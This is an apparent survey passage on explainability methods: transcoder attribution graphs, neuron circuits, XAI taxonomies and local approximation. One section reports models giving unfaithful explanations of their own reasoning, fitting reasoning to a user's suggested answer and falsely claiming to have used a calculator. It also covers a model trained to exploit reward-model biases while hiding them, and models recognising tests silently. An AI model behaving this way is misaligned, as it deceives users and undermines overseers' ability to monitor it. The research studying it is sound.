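A surrogate that often gives a different answer from the original model can't explain why the original gave its answer. Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's output at every layer and token, and add each difference back as a constant error term. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 8, the error term is 2. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations. On that prompt, the local replacement model's activations and output then match the original's exactly.

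Without error terms, a small mistake in an early layer would change the inputs to every later layer, and the mistakes would build up. The features would then respond to values that never occurred in the original run.

But matching the output exactly by adding the missing amount is no evidence that the features are right. The lender's rule A, for example, wrongly approves applicant (1,0,0). Subtracting 1 for that applicant corrects the output but doesn't explain why the applicant was refused. An error term has no interpretation, and the method can't trace what caused it. It also stays fixed when the features change. If their total falls from 8 to 5, the error term still adds 2, so the local replacement model outputs 7, whatever the original MLP would have done.

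### From Dallas to Austin

The local replacement model is simple enough to trace. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one for Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

They start by computing an attribution graph, which has a node for each token in the prompt, active feature, error term and likely output. An edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

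a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activity of feature s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. Because the nonlinear steps between features are frozen, the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. If they are 3, 1 and −0.5, the value is 3.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. An algorithm takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix A, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

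A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

If one feature supplies 0.6 of the input to a second feature, and the second supplies 0.5 of the input to the output, the path through both contributes 0.3. The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. More pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves out more of the computation. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' measure of how much the graph accounts for fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

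People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those with similar roles. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

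The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. LIME, SHAP or a saliency map could have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but could not have identified "Texas" as the intermediate step.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing groups of features in Haiku. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is activation patching again, applied to groups of transcoder features.

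### How much of the trace belongs to the original

By their own judgment, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this rate is difficult to quantify. They describe their published examples as success cases, and even in the successful cases they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, lists "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the risks of such research. A neat diagram of the Dallas prompt could easily give readers that false confidence.

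Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they then made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects on the next layer than for its effects on much later ones.

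Some of the intervention tests are easier to pass than they look. The experimenters usually change many features at once and report the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Their procedure also holds the model's state fixed up to the end of that range, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects will appear. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, because the procedure doesn't guarantee them. So the switch to Sacramento is more convincing than the changes in feature activity.

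Circuit tracing describes steps between input and output, unlike most methods in Gilpin and colleagues' processing class. But the steps in the graph belong to a surrogate, and only the interventions connect them to the original model. The surrogate can also be simpler than the original. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, shortening the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph is easier to read because it omits part of the computation.

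Freezing the attention patterns causes a different kind of gap. The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that depended on where the model attended.

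Error terms can hide just as much. Haiku refused when the team sent it a request for malware in which the words had scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the team could not trace the refusal back to the words. An explanation would be especially useful for unusual prompts like this one, but a transcoder is likely to do badly on them.

### Tracing the original neurons

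Researchers who distrust the surrogate can instead trace the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues tested the common assumption that the resulting circuits would be far too large. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, and sentence beginnings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of examples to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to score it.

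Measuring each neuron's activation inside the MLP, before the layer mixes the neurons together, gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the layer's output.

The method of assigning credit also mattered. They replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. Llama's MLPs use the function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP keeps the 0.88 fixed, so x gets a credit of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the output. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, which would give x a credit of 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the output.

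With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They were about as small as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting its output from its input. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

This approach keeps the original forward pass, which produces the output, and changes only the backward pass, which assigns credit, so it needs no error terms. The credit calculation is still a linear approximation of the model, valid for one input, and it also treats attention patterns as fixed. But this approximation is used only to select neurons, and the scores come from ablating parts of the original model, so a poor selection would lower them.

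Arora and colleagues also traced the state-capital task in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting those neurons. This makes it less likely that the "Texas" step is an artefact of transcoders, although the evidence comes from a different model.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on the automated measures of interpretability they used. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons are hard to interpret. He says the last layer of an old image classifier looked incoherent mainly because its architecture was flawed and the tools for studying it were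 weak. After ordinary improvements to the design, he found at least 99% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that most neurons in much larger models are now understandable too.

Software can do some of the interpretation. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons with similar causes and effects, then have one language model describe each group and another use the description to predict the group's behaviour. They compared these descriptions with human labels for eight groups from the state-capital task. The model predicted which words activate a group about equally well from either, with average correlations of 0.774 for the automatic descriptions and 0.779 for the human ones. It predicted effects on the output better from the automatic descriptions, at 0.812 against 0.648. Because a language model makes the predictions, the scores don't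 show which descriptions a person would find more useful.

### The model's own reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. A model that gives reasons for its answer, or writes out its reasoning before answering, is the current form of what Gilpin and colleagues called an explanation-producing system. Researchers can use circuit tracing to check whether the stated reasons are faithful to the computation that produced the answer.

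Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer instead shows one path that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that handles the last digits. The second path uses features that work like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

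Interventions by Ameisen and colleagues support this account. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the ones digit of 9 + 9. The pattern isn't perfect, since suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91 instead of 92.

Haiku's explanation gives a correct method for adding 36 and 59, but it doesn't seem to be the method Haiku used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

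Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use it. In one of three examples that Lindsey and colleagues compared, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it using the square root of 64, matching its written reasoning. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, though the method could have missed one.

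In the third example, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have calculated by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this by dividing the user's 4 by 5. The true value, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root example, it still gave 8 as the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

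Anyone can test written reasoning by changing a hint in this way, because it requires no access to the model's internals. The graph also shows where the 0.8 came from. But three examples can't show how often written reasoning is unfaithful, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find when they chose these prompts.

Another experiment used a model whose developers had given it a hidden motive. They had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they presented the same text without the conversation format. One bias favoured poems that end with an extra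 rhyme about the task. Suppressing several bias features reduced the model's probability of adding such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. Tracing the computation therefore revealed part of a cause that the model had learned not to mention, though it helped that the researchers knew what to look for.

Written reasoning can also leave out steps without misstating any. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model does more of its reasoning internally, even accurate written reasoning explains less of the answer.

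### Putting internal activity into words

Lindsey's statement, published in December 2026, also announces a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks in full, but this has proved difficult, and it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering at Google DeepMind.

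One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to turn an activation, a long list of numbers from inside the model, into a written description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original.

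The idea is that if the second copy can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain a lot of information about it. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to look for problems and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

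They needed to, because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. It doesn't penalize a false detail if the second copy learns to ignore it, and the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. Like any explanation of a model's representations, even a true description may not explain the model's answer, because a model can hold information that plays no part in that answer.

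Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. It uses Jacobians, tables of how later values respond to small changes in earlier ones, averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readouts. In their early tests, this version was more reliable at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. On the Dallas prompt, the readout might include "Texas" without using a transcoder or graph. Showing that "Texas" led to "Austin" would require an intervention, such as the swap with California.

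## How surveys sort the methods

Guidotti and colleagues list 54 methods in the main table of their survey. They file 22 under model explanation and only seven under outcome explanation. The other 25 come under inspection (13) or transparent design (12).

### Inspection and transparent design

Inspection means producing a picture of how a black box behaves without building a readable model of it. In Definition 3, a function takes the black box b and a dataset D and returns a visual representation v:

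f(b, D) = v.

One example is a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average output changes with one feature. To draw one for low debt in the lender's model, we set low debt to 0 for every applicant and average the outputs, then repeat with low debt set to 1. If all eight types of applicant are equally common, the approval rate rises from 1/4 to 1/2. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws a separate line for each applicant instead of averaging. The lender's model has four possible lines, one for each combination of income and account.

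| Stable income | Existing customer | Output with high debt | Output with low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The average doesn't show that debt affects the decision only for applicants who have a stable income and no account. Neither plot imitates the lender's decisions, so fidelity can't be measured for either.

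Transparent design doesn't start from a black box at all. In Definition 4, a learning algorithm L takes a dataset and returns a readable predictor:

L(D) = c.

The lender would then use c itself to make decisions, as Rudin recommends. Seven of the 12 methods in this category learn rules, and three use prototypes, which are typical examples of each class. The definition allows c to be readable only locally, so a tree with thousands of branches could qualify as long as a person can follow the one path that applies to a given applicant.

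Some of the methods in the table don't fit the definitions. Guidotti and colleagues list Grad-CAM as an outcome explanation, but Definition 2 requires a readable local predictor, and Grad-CAM produces only a heat map. They list integrated gradients under inspection, but integrated gradients explains the output for a particular input, and Definition 3 doesn't include one. Both methods use gradients to mark the parts of one image that affected one output, so a reader would expect them to be in the same category. The survey probably separates them because it describes Grad-CAM's output as a mask, which it associates with the causes of an outcome, and integrated gradients as sensitivity analysis, which it associates with visual tools for inspection.

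Gilpin and colleagues keep the two methods together in the processing class, which also includes LIME and tree extraction. They describe their scheme as coarser than that of Guidotti and colleagues because they focus more on what a method can explain and how to evaluate it. However, their advice on evaluation does not fit every method in such a broad class. For processing explanations, they recommend measuring the error near the input being explained. This suits LIME, but a tree from TREPAN has to cover every relevant input, so a test near one of them would miss most of the tree's mistakes.

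### Surveys after 2018

The next large survey draws on about 400 publications. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, first separate transparent models from post-hoc explanations. They then sort the post-hoc explanations into six types:

- text explanations
- visual explanations
- local explanations
- explanations by example
- explanations by simplification
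- feature relevance explanations

Surrogates count as simplification, whether they imitate the whole model or only part of it. Explanations of a single output can fall under any of the six types. The types overlap because "simplification" describes how someone produces an explanation, "local" how much of the model it covers, and "visual" how the user sees it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that LIME belongs under both simplification and local explanation.

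They also use "local" more loosely than the 2018 surveys. Their local explanations cover a simpler region of the possible inputs, which could include thousands of applicants. Outcome explanation, as Guidotti and colleagues define it, by contrast concerns one record.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define transparency more carefully, distinguishing three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it all in their head, decomposable if they can understand each of its parts, and algorithmically transparent if mathematical analysis can show how it will behave. The lender's rule is simulatable, while a very large decision tree may be only algorithmically transparent. Transparency also depends on the audience. They cite a study on presenting the results of regression models, which are among the simplest in use. People who saw the results as probabilities estimated the outcomes correctly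 in 10% of cases, compared with 46% for people who saw natural frequencies, such as "3 in 10 applicants".

For deep learning, they add a second scheme that extends Gilpin and colleagues' three classes. They list LIME again, this time as a linear proxy that explains a network's processing. They suggest that engineers could use this scheme to choose a method when a model fails, depending on whether they need the model's execution trace or its internal data structures. This doesn't work for LIME, because an engineer who picked it from the processing class would not get an execution trace.

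The 2018 survey's successor, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), shares three of its authors, including Guidotti. It sorts methods by the type of explanation the user receives. For tabular data, the main types are feature importance, rules, prototypes and counterfactuals. For images, they include saliency maps and concept attribution, which measures how sensitive an output is to a concept such as "striped". The survey also labels each method "global" or "local", which keeps the old division between model and outcome explanation, but inspection no longer has a separate label.

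This arrangement makes similar explanations easier to compare and includes counterfactuals, which Definition 2 excludes. It also allows a method to have both labels. SHAP explains one output at a time, but users can combine its values for many records to describe the model in general. Bodria and colleagues do this for 30 people in census data.

Other surveys describe each method along several dimensions instead of forcing it into one category. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven taxonomies published from 2019 to 2021 and found that five took this approach. Their main dimensions are whether the explanation comes from the model's design or is post-hoc, whether the method works on any model, and whether it explains one prediction or the whole model. Of the other six, one sorts mainly by how a method extracts information,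 and another by what it returns. The remaining four, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues', mix these approaches.

LIME can correctly be classified in more than one way. A taxonomy based on functioning would put it with other perturbation methods because it works by altering an input, while one based on results would put it with surrogates because it returns a small linear model. Speith recommends taxonomies based on functioning to people who develop new methods and taxonomies based on results to people choosing a method for an application. He also warns that authors often present their categories as mutually exclusive when one method could belong to several.

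In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys to try to unify their ways of classifying methods. They classify each method separately by locality (whether it explains one output or the whole model), portability (whether it needs access to the model's internals) and object of explanation. Possible objects include the model's processing, its inner representation, its development during training and the data.

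This resolves much of the conflict between the 2018 schemes. Guidotti and colleagues' division between models and outcomes becomes a difference in locality. Two of Gilpin and colleagues' three classes become objects of explanation, and the third, explanation-producing systems, becomes a kind of model. TREPAN can then be classed as global and LIME as local, although both explain processing.

Gilpin and colleagues used "processing" for the question of why a particular input leads to a particular output, but Schwalbe and Finzel use it for parts of the question "How does the model work?" Their usage makes it easier to include global surrogates, but it has little connection to a single output.

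This table shows how each scheme classifies four methods. Not every survey names every method, so some entries give the category for tree extraction or pixel maps in general.

| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Bodria and colleagues | Schwalbe and Finzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Model explanation | Processing: decision tree | Simplification | Rules, global | Processing, global |
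| LIME | Outcome explanation | Processing: linear proxy | Simplification and local explanation | Feature importance, local | Processing, local |
| Grad-CAM | Outcome explanation | Processing: salience map | Feature relevance and visual explanation | Saliency map, local | Processing, local |
| Integrated gradients | Inspection | Processing: salience map | Feature relevance | Saliency map, local | Processing, local |

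### Scope, means and access

Most of these disagreements disappear if we ask three questions about each method.

- **Scope:** does it explain the whole model or one output?
- **Means:** does it fit an imitation of the model, calculate something directly from it, or trace its internal steps?
- **Access:** can someone use it with queries alone, or do they need the model's internals?

Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by a mixture of these questions. "Model explanation" requires a global surrogate, which fixes both the scope and the means. "Inspection" excludes one means, fitting a readable predictor, but allows either scope, so it can include both partial dependence plots and integrated gradients. Gilpin and colleagues' "processing" covers fitted imitations and direct calculations of either scope.

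The grid below places methods from the previous sections by their answers, along with a few others.

| Scope | Means | Queries alone | Internals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Fitted imitation | TREPAN | DeepRED |
| Whole model | Direct calculation | Partial dependence plots | SpRAy |
| Whole model | Trace | Impossible | Circuits, so far only for particular behaviours |
| One output | Fitted imitation | LIME, anchors, LORE | Local replacement models |
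| One output | Direct calculation | Occlusion, counterfactuals | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP |
| One output | Trace | Impossible | Activation patching |

SpRAy groups the heat maps that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces for many inputs by similarity. These groups can reveal distinct patterns in how the model behaves, so SpRAy uses explanations of single outputs as evidence about the whole model.

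LORE is probably the clearest example of outcome explanation under Definition 2. It generates records similar to the one in question, labels them with the black box and fits a decision tree to them. The explanation is the path the record follows through the tree, plus rules that would have led to a different output. For applicant (1,0,0), a tree that reproduced the lender's model would give the path "if income is stable, debt is high and there is no account, refuse". The explanation could also include a rule that approves a similar applicant with low debt.

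Scope determines which inputs a test has to cover, and means determines what kind of test makes sense. We can run an imitation on new inputs and measure its fidelity, but a heat map makes no predictions to compare, and testing a trace requires intervening inside the model. Access determines who can produce the explanation. A regulator who can only submit applications to the lender could fit a tree or search for counterfactuals, but could not use activation patching without the lender's cooperation.

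### Methods that are hard to place

The answers are mostly independent, except that nobody can trace a model's internal steps from its inputs and outputs alone, so two of the cells must be empty.

SHAP doesn't fit neatly under either fitted imitation or direct calculation. Its values follow from a formula, but one way to compute them is to fit a weighted sum, as LIME does. That sum can make predictions, though not necessarily good ones. For applicant (1,0,0), it starts at the average approval rate of 3/8 and adds 5/24 once we know the applicant has a stable income, giving 7/12, while the true approval rate among applicants with a stable income is 3/4. Users of SHAP want a fair division of credit and rarely judge it by such predictions, so it makes more sense to treat it as a direct calculation.

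SHAP's access requirements also vary. Bodria and colleagues describe five ways of computing SHAP values. One works on any model, and the others suit particular types of model. A label such as "model-agnostic" therefore applies to a version of SHAP rather than to SHAP as a whole.

Schwalbe and Finzel considered separating models that imitate the whole black box from helper models that approximate only some aspect of it, such as the influence of each feature. They found the two hard to tell apart, as SHAP illustrates, and decided to call both surrogates. But without the distinction, it is harder to see that fidelity is an appropriate test for TREPAN and not for a heat map. A workable rule is to count a result as an imitation if people use it to predict the black box's outputs on other inputs.

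Surveys also disagree about access. The 2018 table marks TREPAN as applicable to any black box, because it only needs to query the model. Bodria and colleagues mark it as model-specific, because its inventors designed it for neural networks. The 2018 label is more useful to someone who wants to know whether TREPAN would work on a random forest. Bodria and colleagues also mark LRP as model-agnostic, which is hard to defend, since LRP passes relevance back through a network's layers.

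Surveys also disagree about how to classify gradient-based methods. Guidotti and colleagues list an early one, by Baehrens and others, as applicable to any model, while Schwalbe and Finzel call it model-specific. Backpropagation requires access to a network's internals, but anyone who can query a model with a continuous output can also estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly and measuring how the output changes. A survey can therefore classify a method by the access it needs in principle or by the access its usual software needs.

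Schwalbe and Finzel's text describes partial dependence plots as global and ICE plots as their local equivalent, but their summary table marks only ICE as global. The two entries seem to be swapped. Anyone choosing a method from a survey's table should check the label against the method's own description.

Two methods in the same cell can also give different explanations. Bodria and colleagues used Anchors and LORE to explain one model's income predictions for the same people in a census dataset. Both methods explain a single output with rules, using only queries to the model. One of the rules from Anchors included the person's family relationship, which most of the other methods in the comparison also ranked as important, but none of LORE's rules included it. A user can learn from the grid what kind of explanation to expect, but not which of two explanations to believe.

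### Cells that older surveys leave empty

The older surveys include few methods that belong in the cells for traces. Only three of the 54 methods in Guidotti and colleagues' table explain a network through the activity of its neurons, and the table lists all three under inspection. Gilpin and colleagues' processing class also contains no real traces.

Their representation class comes closer, since it covers what a network's internal parts stand for. It contained far fewer methods than the other two, and they suggested that this was because such methods are hard to evaluate. User studies are not always suitable, and it is difficult to show that adding or removing a representation improves performance.

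Circuit tracing fits more than one of these classes. Lindsey and colleagues found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and their explanation needs both the label "Texas", which describes a representation, and the effect of those features on the answer, which is part of the processing.

The local replacement models behind those graphs also belong in a cell that had no obvious entry in 2018. Like LIME, they explain one output with a fitted imitation, but they could also go under "trace" if interventions in the original model confirm their steps.

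The trace cell for the whole model is still only partly filled. Arora and colleagues' circuits for subject-verb agreement apply to many sentences, but they don't explain everything the language model does, so they fall between the grid's two scopes. Speith reports that Sokol and Flach had already proposed a middle category, "cohort", for explanations of a group of inputs. An anchor with wide coverage would fit there too, and so would a rule about all of the lender's applicants without a stable income.

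Transparent design falls outside the grid because the model and its explanation are the same thing. Schwalbe and Finzel note that such an explanation automatically has 100% fidelity. They separate transparent models from self-explaining ones, which produce an attention map or a written reason with each output. The separation is sensible because the map or written reason can be wrong about how the model reached its decision, as Haiku's account of its addition was.

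### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys haven't settled on a replacement for the 2018 categories. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) summarises both 2018 schemes but sorts explanations by the stage of work they explain. Its framework has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel that communicates results to users. It places most existing work in explainable AI under the model's output.

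In the lender's case, this framework would cover which past loans the developers used as training data, why they chose this type of model and how often it makes mistakes. A regulator may need that information as much as an explanation of the rule. But a global surrogate and an explanation of one refusal both concern the model's output, so the framework does little to distinguish them, and the older distinctions are still needed.

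Paterakis and colleagues also propose an AI agent, built on a language model, that would run explanation tools and put the results into words suited to each user. This could help a loan applicant who can't read a plot of SHAP values, but the agent could also misdescribe a correct explanation.

They also try to settle the field's vocabulary, defining interpretability as how a model made a decision and explainability as why it made it. Schwalbe and Finzel instead use "how" for questions about the whole model and "why" for questions about a single decision. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as the procedures it runs to make itself understandable. A reader told that a method "explains how a model works" therefore has to check which meaning the writer intended.

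In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) separates two of the questions in the grid, what a method explains and how it provides the explanation. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The separation makes it easy to describe a decision tree fitted to the agent's choices, because the tree is the same means of explanation for two different targets. Someone can read the whole tree to understand the agent's strategy or follow one path to understand a single action.

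Gilpin and colleagues' classes still apply to language models better than those of Guidotti and colleagues. Studies of what a model's activations represent still fall under representation, circuit tracing now explains processing in the literal sense, and a model that writes out its reasoning is an explanation-producing system. Global surrogates are much less useful, because no short tree or list of rules could imitate everything a large language model does. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues concentrates on models' internal mechanisms, which the 2018 surveys covered only briefly.

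The conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified show roughly how far research has moved in the same direction. Of their 617 papers, 31% concerned concepts, 19% were mechanistic work on models' internals, and 18% concerned attribution. If no paper counts towards more than one of these topics, only 32% are left for everything else, including surrogates. By comparison, 41% of the methods in Guidotti and colleagues' table were for model explanation, and about 6% explained networks through the activity of their neurons. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Guidotti and colleagues counted methods they had selected for a survey, while Moshkovitz and colleagues counted papers from three conferences. But the difference is large enough to suggest a real change in what researchers study.

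The same count helps explain why the methods are so difficult to sort. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what their explanations should achieve. When a paper doesn't say what its method explains, survey writers have to infer it. Guidotti and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed only implicitly indicated whether a method was global or local. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted post-hoc methods first by their inventors' intentions, which two careful readers of the same paper could easily infer differently.

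## What the explanation of one outcome reveals about the model

Under Guidotti and colleagues' definitions, explaining an outcome means imitating the model, as explaining the whole model does, but on a smaller scale. If the imitation is good, a user should also be able to learn something from it about how the model treats similar inputs.

### One formula for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make this idea precise. Local function approximation means choosing, from a class G of readable models, the model g that minimises

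E[ℓ(b, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here b is the black box, x is the input to explain, and ξ is a random change to x. Z is the distribution of those changes, which sets the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how much the outputs of g and b differ on the altered input. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when g and b agree throughout the neighbourhood. A global surrogate fits the same formula if Z covers all relevant inputs.

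Han and colleagues show that eight methods follow from different choices of Z and ℓ. In all eight, g is a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation.

| Method | How it alters the input | What the weighted sum has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | Adds Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
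| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the input by a number very close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Switches features off, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP by regression) | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Drop in output |

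SmoothGrad, for example, can be derived by matching the slopes of a weighted sum to the black box's slopes at noisy copies of the input x. A weighted sum has the same slope everywhere, given by its weights w. The mean of the black box's slopes minimises the average squared distance from them, so w is that mean, which SmoothGrad computes. If the slopes at three copies are 1, 2 and 6, then w is 3. As the noise shrinks, every copy approaches x and the mean becomes the ordinary gradient.

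To check the theory, Han and colleagues used data on life expectancy in 193 countries and on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. They used seven of the methods to explain 100 test cases per model, applying each method once with a standard software library and once with the formula. The two versions of each method gave very similar explanations.

But the fit is looser than the table suggests. When features are continuous, LIME's weighted sum takes on/off switches as input while the black box takes the actual values, and Han and colleagues say this isn't true function approximation. Integrated gradients has a similar mismatch, and correcting its loss would remove the multiplication by the input and produce a different method.

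DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can't be approximating the function a network computes, because they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Han and colleagues also rule out guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, arguing that their maps don't depend on the model. But Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which suggests that its maps do depend on the model.

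### No explanation is good in every neighbourhood

Let d be the smallest worst-case error any model in G can achieve over all possible inputs. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem. To prove it, they take the input where the explanation is most wrong and draw a straight line to it from x. This line is a neighbourhood of x that contains the explanation's worst error, which can't be smaller than d.

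For the lender's model and weighted sums, d is 1/3. The sum

−1/3 + 2/3 × income + 1/3 × low debt + 1/3 × account

is never off by more than that for any of the eight applicants, and no other weighted sum does better. By contrast, the sum that exactly fitted applicant (1,0,0) and the three nearest applicants is off by 2 for applicant (0,1,1).

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bad neighbourhood contains any case a user cares about. It is also trivial when the black box is itself a weighted sum, because d is then zero. But it does imply that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until someone has chosen a neighbourhood.

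The results of tests of explanations also depend on how the inputs are altered. Han and colleagues altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group of methods did best on the test that resembled its own way of altering inputs, so the design of the benchmark largely determines which method scores highest.

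### The same form can answer different questions

To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that if the black box is a weighted sum, the explanation should return its weights. On continuous data, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient pass this test. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

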